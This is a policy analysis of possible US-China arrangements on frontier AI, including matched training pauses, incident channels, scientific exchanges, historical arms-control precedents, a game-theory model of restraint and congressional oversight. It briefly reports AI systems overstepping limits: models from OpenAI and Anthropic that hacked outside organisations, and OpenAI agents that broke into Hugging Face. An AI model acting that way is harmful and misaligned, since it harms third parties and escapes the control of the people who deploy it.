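Trump could announce, for instance, that American companies had agreed not to train larger models for 60 days, and that they would extend the pause for another 60 if Chinese companies did the same. He would first have to persuade the American companies. At the start of Gan's simulation, a follower six months behind gains about 0.8 months on the leader for each month the leader pauses. If China didn't respond, the United States would lose about a month and a half of its lead, which is a real loss but a smaller one than Bessent's remark suggests.

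Beijing would also want to know that the pause was real. Satellites could detect a drop in heat from a large data centre, but the company might have moved the training elsewhere or lost customers. A delayed product release is easy to see, but it means little if the developer keeps using the model internally. The clearest step for a Chinese company would be to withhold the weights of a model that is good at hacking, because anyone could check that they were not online.

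Two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, voluntarily paused training new models after their systems hacked outside organisations, and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. Anthropic has since called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". "Lawful" probably refers to competition law, which can forbid rivals from agreeing to delay their products.

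The Center for American Progress suggests a less demanding arrangement, in which the two governments would define in advance what counts as a "genuine security threat", the term the Chinese broadcaster used, and slow AI development only if one occurred. An attack like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, might meet the definition. Nothing would force either side to keep its word, but each would know what the other had said it would do.

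### Exchanges among scientists and testing institutes

Talks between American and Chinese scientists can help both countries spot dangers earlier, but they may also help a rival build stronger models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of cooperation and judges verification and shared protocols less risky than infrastructure and evaluations. The table gives examples of what could be shared in each area and what might leak.

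| Area | Safer to share | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to prove how much compute a training run used | The work reveals how a data centre protects itself, or a rival hides a backdoor in the tool |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident; standards for protecting weights | One side pushes standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | General software for running safety tests | The software also speeds up ordinary AI development |
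| Evaluations | The list of dangers that each side tests for | Detailed tests reveal weapons knowledge or weak points in national networks |

Sharing a safety device with an enemy has a good precedent. Bucknall and colleagues write that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early locks were so simple that American experts could explain them without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

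Safety and capability are harder to separate in AI. Sheehan would share a technique that made a model, say, 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, though nobody can reliably measure either quantity. The Center for American Progress goes further and wants both countries to publish their latest research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and control. It argues that the United States might gain even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could build the American methods into models used worldwide.

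A promise to publish everything would be too broad. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers people prefer. Researchers developed the method partly for safety, but it also made chatbots much more useful. American reviewers would need to consider each new technique separately before it is published.

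The Asia Society thinks the risk of AI helping people build biological or nuclear weapons could be the easiest early subject for cooperation, since neither government wants terrorists to have that help. But Bucknall and colleagues warn that testing models for this risk involves sensitive security information. Both can be right, because American and Chinese scientists could compare how often they test, who does the testing and what they do when a model fails, while keeping the test questions and answers secret.

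Cyber tests would be harder, because a test for breaking into networks is almost a tool for it. American officials also accuse China of hacking critical infrastructure. Studying past incidents is a safer way to discuss the subject. Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says honestly showing what Americans have observed would be a powerful way to influence China. The Center for American Progress proposes a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack, with time for Chinese questions.

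The visiting experts would learn from the answers even without access to any model. Sheehan argues that a conversation often reveals whether officials have thought seriously about a risk. An official could recite prepared answers about testing for dangerous capabilities, but would find it harder to explain why a particular test failed and what the testers changed afterwards.

### Who would run these arrangements?

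Neither country has a single body that can test advanced models, command the relevant agencies and negotiate abroad. The Asia Society calls this the *expertise-authority gap*, meaning that the people who understand the models are often not the people with power over them.

| Arrangement | Likely American bodies | Likely Chinese bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | State Department, with the government's cybersecurity agency | Cyberspace Administration of China, with the foreign ministry |
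| Military statements | White House and Defense Department | Central Military Commission |
| Parallel rules | Congress, the Commerce Department and security agencies | Cyberspace Administration and industry ministry |
| Matching restraint | White House, with the companies' consent | Party leadership, through the ministries |
| Scientific exchanges | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Energy Department laboratories | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutes |

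CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the American government, but it can't stop a company from releasing one. In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its test reports. The White House cyber office has competed for control of model testing, and Trump has since replaced its director too, after a series of technology outages. Chinese officials might reasonably be unsure who their American counterpart is.

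The Energy Department offers more continuity on nuclear risks. Its specialists have run classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024. The State Department runs a round-the-clock centre that exchanges arms control notices with other governments, so it also has experience with urgent messages.

China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, created in 2025. This network of institutions does not test models itself, although some members do. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner. The Cyberspace Administration has real power over companies but specialises in online content and data.

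The trade officials who lead the dialogue can't fill all these gaps. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, objects in *AI Dialogue with China* that the Treasury "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety". By contrast, Bill Bishop, writing in the China newsletter Sinocism, wants Bessent and He Lifeng to lead a permanent dialogue that meets four times a year, because senior chairs can make agencies take part. Scientists and officials from the Chinese armed forces and security ministries would attend as needed. Bishop says he drafted the proposal with an AI model.

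The disagreement is partly about which job the chairs should do. Bessent has the access to Trump that CAISI lacks, but he shouldn't write test standards. MacCarthy and Schonander think the 2024 Geneva meeting went badly because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats, so they want each delegation to include both senior officials and engineers. They would also keep export controls off the agenda.

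### Would the talks help China or create false confidence?

R Street supports talking to China but warns that talks can lead to limits that only the honest side obeys. It cites Japan, which accepted naval limits in 1922 but later renounced them and began building freely, after its rivals had spent years designing fleets to fit the treaty. It also cites the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built an enormous programme to make them. R Street thinks the problem would be worse with AI, because an observer can't easily tell permitted research from forbidden research.

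Both examples are formal treaties, so they are a better argument against an unverifiable AI treaty than against an incident channel. R Street accepts this distinction and supports crisis channels and voluntary norms, but asks American negotiators to avoid binding commitments. Informal talks could still lead to harmful concessions, particularly if Bessent wanted an achievement to announce at a summit. To avoid this, Sheehan recommends walking away if Chinese officials offer safety measures only in exchange for chips.

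China could also use the meetings to learn about American technology. Joint work on models or cyber tests carries a considerable risk of this, while a notice telling a hospital which network addresses to block carries very little. American officials can reduce the risk by choosing the subjects carefully, though they will sometimes misjudge what a Chinese engineer could learn from an answer that looks harmless.

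False confidence is harder to prevent. A president who had just announced a success with Xi might be slow to believe evidence that China was breaking its word. Sheehan replies that the talks are supposed to build confidence that the other side understands the risks, not confidence in its intentions. That distinction is useful to specialists, but a president may not maintain it when speaking publicly.

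The United States can protect itself by asking how much worse off it would be if China were lying. If Beijing hid its accidents, having a channel would do the United States little harm, provided it kept watching its own networks. It would also still benefit from safety rules adopted for its own protection. In the example above, a 60-day pause that China didn't match would shorten the US lead by about six weeks. The United States would risk far more if the Pentagon removed a defence against autonomous weapons because of the unwritten Shenzhen understanding.

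## How well have informal arrangements between rivals held?

Informal restraint between rivals has a mixed record. It has lasted for years when each side could see what the other was doing, or had little to gain by cheating. It has held less well when a government could gain by cheating in secret. Crisis calls between Washington and Beijing have often failed because Chinese officials declined to take them.

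### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

In August 1958 Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop American nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union stopped too. The pause would start on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva. Both sides hurried to finish their tests. The United States set off 37 devices in Nevada in the seven weeks before the deadline, and the Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. Eisenhower said the Soviet tests had released him from his promise but that he would keep it for the time being, and the Soviet Union then stopped testing.

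Eisenhower let his pledge to suspend nuclear tests lapse at the end of 1959 and promised only to give notice before resuming them. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union went almost 34 months in all without exploding a nuclear weapon.

Neither country could have hidden a large explosion, because aircraft collected the radioactive debris and seismographs recorded the shock. Very small experiments were easier to hide. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, secretly carried out a few dozen in which a bomb's core released less nuclear energy than a pound of explosive. American officials decided that these did not count as tests.

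The moratorium ended publicly, but with little warning. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled in his memoirs that Nikita Khrushchev told weapons scientists on 10 July 1961 that testing would resume that autumn. Moscow announced the decision at the end of August, during the Berlin crisis, and exploded a bomb on 1 September. More than 50 tests followed in about two months, including the largest human-made explosion ever. The United States conducted a small underground test two weeks after the Soviet restart, but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

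A country observing an AI pause could prepare in the same way, by collecting chips, data and code without training anything. It could then start a very large training run the day it announced the pause was over.

The nuclear powers have kept a much longer informal moratorium on nuclear testing since the 1990s, although the test ban treaty has not entered into force. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused Russia and China of breaking the moratorium in a speech circulated as *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*. He said China had carried out an explosive test on 22 June 2020 and muffled the seismic signal. He gave no seismic data, and China denies the charge. If he is right, the cheating has been limited to tests small enough to hide, and the large tests that everyone can detect have stopped.

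### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use in battle, off its ships and attack submarines. Bush had not negotiated any of this with Mikhail Gorbachev, but he asked Gorbachev to respond. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. By July, Bush could report that the American withdrawal was complete. The START I treaty, signed two months before Bush's announcement, had taken nine years to negotiate.

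Nobody inspected the Soviet cuts. Published estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 range from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000 warheads, and Moscow later said it had cut its stock by three quarters. In recent years the American government has estimated Russia's tactical stockpile at 1,000 to 2,000 warheads.

DiNanno told the Geneva conference that the United States had "earnestly abided by its commitments", while Russia failed to remove or destroy its weapons and then modernised and expanded them. The claim that Russia failed to remove or destroy them is hard to reconcile with so large a fall in numbers. His claim about modernisation is better supported, and American officials have long said that Russia kept some ground-force warheads it had promised to eliminate.

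The withdrawals went as well as they did because neither government was giving up much. American commanders had little use left for nuclear artillery. After the attempted coup in Moscow that August, both presidents wanted Soviet warheads out of republics that were about to become independent. Each would probably have made most of the cuts whatever the other did. This makes 1991 a good precedent for parallel safety rules but a poor one for a pause in AI training, which would require both countries to give up something they badly want.

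### The cyber understanding of 2015

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in Washington on 25 September 2015 that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies. Ordinary spying on governments remained allowed. As in September 2026, the two sides published separate accounts of what they had agreed. Obama had some leverage, because American prosecutors had indicted five Chinese officers for such thefts in 2014 and his officials were preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi arrived.

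The best-known measurement is *Red Line Drawn* (2016), in which the security company FireEye tracked network break-ins by 72 groups it believed operated from China. The monthly number fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

The fall in Chinese hacking that FireEye detected began in mid-2014, more than a year before the announcement, so the agreement may not have been the main cause. FireEye suggested several others. The indictments and press reports had embarrassed Beijing. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private clients. And the remaining hackers may have become more skilful, in which case FireEye could have detected fewer break-ins even if the true number had not fallen.

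American officials later said that China had broken its word. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men it said worked with China's Ministry of State Security over a hacking campaign that reached companies through the firms managing their computers. Prosecutors dated the campaign back to 2014, so if they were right, some theft continued throughout the quiet period. China denied the accusations. Based on the numbers, I think the understanding reinforced a decline already under way, and the threat of sanctions caused much of that decline.

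### Calls that nobody answered

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island with 24 people aboard. The two presidents had a direct line, but the armed forces did not. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, yet for hours he could not reach anyone who could help. China held the crew for 11 days, until Washington sent a carefully worded letter of regret.

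The two defence ministries set up their own telephone line in 2008. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, saying the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for a call. It had cancelled several regular military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

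The equipment worked in 2023, but Beijing withholds contact to show displeasure, and a Chinese officer can say little until the Party leadership has decided what happened. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that in July 2024 China also broke off discussions on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

Calls have gone better when the caller wanted to explain his own side's conduct. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an attack. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, later told the Senate that he had called his Chinese counterpart to say none was coming. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, Lyndon Johnson used the Moscow hotline to explain that American carrier aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship, not to join the fighting.

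An AI incident channel would mostly carry messages of this kind. Written messages would suit it better than phone calls, since an angry government can read a list of network addresses without agreeing to talk. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism to Trump and Vladimir Putin at their three-way meeting in Shenzhen. The mechanism's value would depend on whether its staff had standing orders to accept messages during a quarrel.

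### New START's limits after February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a legal limit on their long-range nuclear weapons. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to keep to its numerical limits. The American government later thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit in parts of 2024. But it concluded "with high confidence" that there had been no large-scale activity above the limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

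In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's caps for another year if Washington did the same. Trump called it a "good idea" but never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). When the treaty ended, he said he wanted a better one.

US and Russian officials reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding in Abu Dhabi that week. The Independent's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* reports that Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov confirmed the two sides had talked about arms control but said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere". Six days after New START expired, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Moscow would stay within the treaty's limits as long as the United States did. CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons*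 (2026) reports that the two countries did agree to restore the high-level military contacts they had suspended in late 2021.

Washington made no matching promise. DiNanno called the expiry "the end of U.S. unilateral restraint" and said the United States could enlarge its deployed forces if the president ordered it.

Reports differ on whether the US has begun putting more missiles on its submarines. Within days, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the Navy was doing so on some of them. This was probably a loose summary of a New York Times article. According to *雷根後首位 川普擬擴張核武軍備* (2026), in Taiwan's Liberty Times, that article reported an intention to reopen launch tubes that the treaty had closed, four on each of 14 submarines. In October, a naval officer still counted 20 working tubes out of 24 on each submarine (Howard, *Fewer Boomers. Fewer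 Tubes. More Adversaries*, 2026), so the Navy had evidently not reopened them all.

Either country could also put extra warheads on missiles already in service, which would be much harder for outsiders to see. Before the treaty expired, Knox (2026) estimated in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* that each side could field hundreds more weapons within weeks and double its deployed forces within a few years. Höller (2026) points out in *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says* that without inspections or data exchanges, each must rely on its intelligence services to tell whether the other has started adding warheads.

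On 11 November, Russia and the other members of its military alliance said they regretted that nobody had carried out Putin's proposal, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026). The Korea Times reports that the three-way declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November set no date for nuclear talks, and that Putin admitted nobody would be forced to comply with it. The next day, his deputy foreign minister said he saw no grounds for saying that arms control talks would resume, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026).

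Russia has made only a conditional promise and the American government has kept its options open, so there is no mutual arrangement. After SALT II, by contrast, both presidents publicly said they would observe the limits. One-sided restraint may still last for some time, because adding warheads costs money and encourages the other side to do the same.

### When restraint pays without a court or an inspector

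The political scientist Robert Axelrod explained in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) how rivals can cooperate when nobody can enforce their promises. In a version of his model with two countries, each chooses every month whether to hold back or race. A country that races secretly while the other holds back gets *T* points, for temptation. Each gets *R* points if both hold back and *P* if both race. Axelrod's computer tournaments used *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1.

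Each government also gives next month a weight *d*, between 0 and 1, compared with this month. The weight is lower if the government is more impatient or more doubtful that the arrangement will survive. For example, *d* = 0.9 could describe a perfectly patient government that sees a one-in-ten chance each month that outside events will end the arrangement.

A country that always holds back, and whose rival does too, can expect

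*R* + *dR* + *d*<sup>2</sup>*R* + … = *R* / (1 − *d*)

If it cheats, it gets *T* for the *k* months before its rival finds out. The rival then races as well, so it gets *P* from then on. In total it can expect

[*T*(1 − *d*<sup>*k*</sup>) + *Pd*<sup>*k*</sup>] / (1 − *d*)

Holding back is at least as good as cheating when

*d*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With Axelrod's payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4, or one half. At *d* = 0.9, restraint is worth 30 points. Cheating is worth 28.7 points if detection takes six months and 30.9 if it takes seven, so restraint is the better choice only if cheating is detected within six months.

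| Weight on next month (*d*) | Longest lag that restraint survives | *d*<sup>*k*</sup> at that lag | *d*<sup>*k*</sup> one month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 months | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 6 months | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 3 months | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 1 month | 0.70 | 0.49 |

The only penalty for breaking an informal arrangement is that the rival resumes racing. Detection therefore deters violations only if a response follows, as the strategist Fred Iklé argued in *After Detection—What?* (1961), an article DiNanno quoted in Geneva.

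The model fits the history fairly well. In 1958 each side could detect a large test within days, so there was little to gain from cheating in secret, and the moratorium lasted until Moscow decided it preferred open testing. In 1991 the temptation to cheat was small. If *T*, the payoff from cheating, were 3.2 instead of 5, restraint at *d* = 0.9 would survive a detection lag of 22 months.

Hacking offered a large gain and took a long time to detect. The security company Mandiant reported that intruders discovered in 2015 had typically been inside a network for 146 days. That lag of about five months is short enough at *d* = 0.9 but too long at *d* = 0.8. Identifying the culprits well enough to charge them took years.

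In the model, the game has no fixed end. If both sides know that the arrangement will stop on a certain date, a country whose cheating takes six months to detect can cheat for the last six without facing retaliation. Even if it values every month equally, it gains from cheating once fewer than 12 months remain. Its rival can work this out and may decide to cheat earlier still. In theory, this reasoning repeats until neither side shows restraint even at the start. In experiments, people usually cooperate until fairly near the end, longer than the theory predicts, but a known end date still makes cheating more attractive.

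A bigger problem for AI is the assumption that the rival can always go back to racing on equal terms. If a secret lead settled the contest, the cheat would keep getting 5 points a month and no value of *d* below 1 would stop it. Even a modest chance of such a lead does damage. Call that chance *w*. The condition becomes

*d*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *w*) ≥ 1/2

At *d* = 0.9, restraint fails if *w* is above about 6 per cent when detection takes six months, or above about 31 per cent when it takes three. A government that takes superintelligence seriously might well put the chance above 6 per cent. Gan's critical window expresses the same danger in terms of how long a rival would have to respond.

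### The chip rule and the trade truce

Since mid-November, the United States and China have had a practical test of reciprocity over trade and chips, though not over limits on AI. On 16 November the American commerce department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip controls by renting computers abroad. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100s. Using chips a data centre already has for this purpose can also require authorisation.

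China's commerce ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. Washington said it was only closing a gap in existing restrictions. Because those understandings are mostly unwritten, outsiders can't tell whether the rule violated them, and the two governments may sincerely disagree. Axelrod's model doesn't account for disputes over whether one side cheated.

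| Date | What happened, or is due |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | Washington issues the chip rule |
| 19 November | The rule takes effect; Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 24 November | China extends its pause on a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| 25 November | Washington announces plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China |
| 26 November | China says it "reserves the right to take necessary measures" |
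| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce expires |
| 27 January | China's pause on the minerals ban expires |

China thus noticed the American move at once and still extended the minerals pause, which the Straits Times describes as a key element of the truce. Extending it was more forgiving than the permanent punishment in the model, and sensible, since retaliating over minerals could also have ended tariff relief. But Beijing extended the pause by only two months. Its general licensing rules and its ban on sales for American military use also remain, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told Voice of America (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

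The truce may have restrained Washington too. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary had delayed export restrictions on a Singapore company to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). This is weak evidence because Trump was guessing about a colleague under pressure.

Tariffs and export bans are public, so detection takes no time. Restraint in AI would be much harder to see, and the January deadline would weigh on it more heavily. Assume that any informal AI pause would collapse if the truce did, and that the deadline is a month away. With *q* as the chance of renewal, *d* = 0.9 and a six-month lag, a government would keep the pause only if

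5.31*q* ≥ 1 + 3.69*q*

The left side is the weight of the months after detection, and the right side is the weight of those before it. This requires *q* to be at least 61 per cent. If each side could detect cheating within three months, *q* would only need to be 18 per cent. Faster detection can therefore make up for a shaky truce, and it may be easier to arrange than a permanent trade settlement.

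The September and November understandings on AI depend on these conditions to different degrees. Neither country gains much by dropping the incident channel, so it could survive a low *d* if officials answer. The Shenzhen understanding on human control of weapons is less secure because a breach might never be detected. As the detection delay *k* grows without limit, *d*<sup>*k*</sup> falls to zero, and only self-interest would keep either army to the understanding. Under a mutual training pause, which neither government has agreed to, both sides would be strongly tempted to cheat, and breaches would be detected slowly.

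The truce depends on Trump and Xi as much as the AI understandings do, because its extension also came out of their meetings (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump leaves office in January 2029. If Beijing were sure that his successor would drop an AI pause, and did not need to fear detection for the first six months, it would have an incentive to cheat from January 2028. A successor could remove that incentive by endorsing the pause during the campaign.

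Pressure on the arrangements will probably grow much sooner. Democrats take control of Congress in January, days before the truce expires. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, told The Straits Times that Democrats were signalling that they would push for strict controls on advanced chips.

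## Can Congress stop an informal arrangement, and can one grow into a treaty?

Congress can require the president to disclose many informal arrangements with China, and it can withhold the money or legal powers that some of them need. But it would struggle to stop him from opening an incident channel. Informal steps can help a later treaty when they produce evidence that senators trust, but they can also make a treaty seem unnecessary.

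### What the president has to report

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the State Department to send Congress the text of binding agreements that had not gone to the Senate. Presidents could avoid the act by making an agreement non-binding, and they often did. The law professors Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway collected more than 3,000 American joint statements and other non-binding agreements for *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023). The government had no central record of them.

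In December 2022 Congress extended the act to some non-binding agreements. Each month, the Secretary of State must send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the texts of agreements concluded in the previous month. The Secretary must also explain the legal authority for each one and list any new laws needed to carry it out.

The act applies to a "qualifying non-binding instrument". Under the U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*, an instrument made with a foreign government or organisation qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy. It also qualifies if the chair or ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of either foreign affairs committee writes to the Secretary about it. Each party holds two of those four posts, so Republicans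 will keep this power when Democrats take over both committees in January.

The amendment has a large exemption for non-binding instruments made under authorities that the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies rely on. According to Cogan (2023, *Contemporary Practice of the United States Relating to International Law*), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee said the amendment could not have become law without that exemption.

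The penalties for breaking the reporting rules are weak. Under the State Department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), failing to comply doesn't affect an instrument's status or give anyone a right to sue. In June 2026 the GAO, Congress's audit office, published its first review of the department's compliance. The department had reported 311 agreements and instruments in 18 months, but in Lawfare's summary it had done "not terribly well". Congress has used stronger pressure before, restricting spending for fiscal years 2005 to 2007 on binding agreements whose texts it had not received within 60 days.

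### Would the AI arrangements be reported?

| Arrangement | Would the State Department have to report it? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| September announcement of the incident channel | Probably not | The White House has already published it |
| Detailed rules for the channel | Probably yes | Which agency concludes them |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | Probably not | Whether the two sides make it binding |
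| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Unclear | Whether a spoken understanding counts |

The State Department's rules usually don't require it to report the general outcomes of senior officials' meetings if they become public within 30 days, as the September announcement did. But a later document specifying which incidents to report, and how quickly, would be more than a general outcome. It would start an important new policy towards China, which is one of the factors used to judge significance under the rules.

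Suppose Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent signed such a non-binding document on 15 December 2026 and it took effect at once. The Treasury would have to give the State Department the text by 30 December. Congress should receive it by the end of January, and the public by mid-April unless it was classified. If an intelligence agency signed the same document under its own authority, the government would not have to report it. A binding version would have to go to Congress whichever agency signed it, because the exemption covers only non-binding instruments.

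The committees can't use the act to get a draft. Its definition includes instruments still "under negotiation", but the duty to send texts applies only to finished ones. The committees therefore can't use the act to get the text of the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced after Shenzhen until officials complete them.

The planned memorandum on military crisis communication will probably fall under the defence exemption, which even a letter from a committee chair can't override. The Armed Services committees could still ask the Pentagon for the memorandum and, if it refused, write a requirement into the annual defence bill.

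The Shenzhen understanding is the hardest case because it has no published text. The act requires officials to write down the substance of "oral international agreements", meaning binding ones. It has no similar requirement for non-binding understandings, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might treat the omission as deliberate. The State Department could also argue that a conversation isn't an "instrument", or that one about military decisions falls under the defence exemption. The second argument would be weaker, because the president made the understanding and the Treasury secretary announced it.

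The White House had not published its own account of the Shenzhen meeting by 20 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. If it publishes one by 19 December, the 30-day exception will probably apply, and Congress would at least have wording to ask about. Without a published account, a committee could call Bessent to testify about which of his two formulas the presidents agreed to.

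Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), wants working teams to put the presidents' understandings into practice. If those teams wrote rules for military AI, the Pentagon would probably handle them on the American side, and the exemption would apply again. Congress could therefore have the least right to see the understanding that most affects the use of force.

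### The El Salvador request

Congress has already used the act to obtain a text the administration had not handed over. In February 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that El Salvador would detain people deported from the United States. Over the next two months, the administration sent about 280 people to a high-security prison there. Two House Democrats, Meeks and Castro (2025), complained on 17 April that their committee's staff had asked for the agreement several times and received nothing.

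That month, Shaheen, the ranking Democrat on Senate Foreign Relations, wrote to Rubio that her letter was the "written communication" the act requires. The department sent the diplomatic notes to Congress with its report for May. In July it declassified and released three documents about the arrangement, according to a letter by Senator Chris Murphy (2025).

The request produced the text, but only after the flights had taken place. This shows why the Cato Institute (2026) warns that "transparency is not the same as consent". With an AI arrangement, the delay might matter less if the text set up a channel that would run for years. It would matter more if the president had promised to relax chip controls, because China could receive the chips before senators read the promise.

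Shaheen's letter also mentions that in January 2025 she asked the Biden administration, which her own party led, for a memorandum with Vietnam on cybersecurity. That subject is closer to an AI incident channel.

### Cutting off the money

Congress can forbid officials to spend public money on a particular kind of cooperation. The best-known example involving China is the *Wolf Amendment*, named after Congressman Frank Wolf. Congress has included it in annual spending laws since 2011, barring NASA and the White House science office from working bilaterally with China. Later versions allow exceptions if the agency certifies that the activity won't transfer sensitive technology or involve Chinese officials responsible for human rights abuses.

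The science office tested the ban almost immediately, spending about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials in May 2011. Congress's auditors concluded that this was illegal, but the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel said that Congress could not use its control of spending to stop the president's chosen representatives from conducting diplomacy. No court settled the disagreement. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has since declined to decide whether the president has exclusive authority over diplomatic relations.

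The Wolf Amendment wouldn't stop the current AI dialogue, because it doesn't cover the Treasury or the State Department. It doesn't cover the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation either, but the annual bill that contains the amendment also funds Commerce, so Congress could easily draft language to add the centre.

A wider ban would most hurt the arrangements that need funding. Trump could still call Xi, and two officials could exchange a few messages at almost no cost. But a permanent incident desk needs staff and secure computers, and a scientific exchange needs laboratories and travel. So Congress could damage the practical cooperation most likely to prevent accidents while leaving the presidents free to make vague statements.

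### Export-control bills

Congress could also take away things that Trump might offer China. Bills on advanced chips would write restrictions into law so that he can't trade them away.

| Bill | What it would do | Last confirmed step |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require exporters to be able to locate advanced chips | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version, 42–0 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, as it can with arms sales | The same committee approved it in January 2026, 42–2 |
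| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to chips that foreigners use over the internet | The House passed it in January 2026, 369–22 |

There is no confirmation that any of these had become law by early December. This Congress ends on 3 January, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce any unfinished bills. Their easiest option before then is to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually finishes in December. In 2025 the Senate added to that bill a rule giving American customers priority for advanced chips, but negotiators removed it from the final version.

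The Commerce Department's November rule already restricts remote access, but Trump can withdraw it. He recently suggested to Fox News that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, CNA reports. A law like the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress vote on whether to stop those sales.

None of these bills would close the incident channel, but they could make China less willing to use it, since Beijing links chips to the wider relationship. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, told CNA that after the midterms Trump has less room to deliver what he promised.

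### A review law like the one on Iran

In 2015 Congress passed a law to review a non-binding agreement before the president could fully carry it out. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act required Barack Obama to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran, even a purely political commitment, within five days of reaching it. Congress then had 30 days to consider it, or 60 if the text arrived during the summer. In the meantime, Obama couldn't lift the sanctions that Congress had imposed. The Senate passed the act 98 to 1. The only vote against the act came from Tom Cotton, who wanted Congress to treat the deal as a treaty.

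Under this act, the deal needed far less support than a treaty would have. Its opponents needed 60 votes to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, and would have needed 67 to override a veto by Obama. They got only 58 votes to end debate, so the deal went ahead with the support of just 42 senators.

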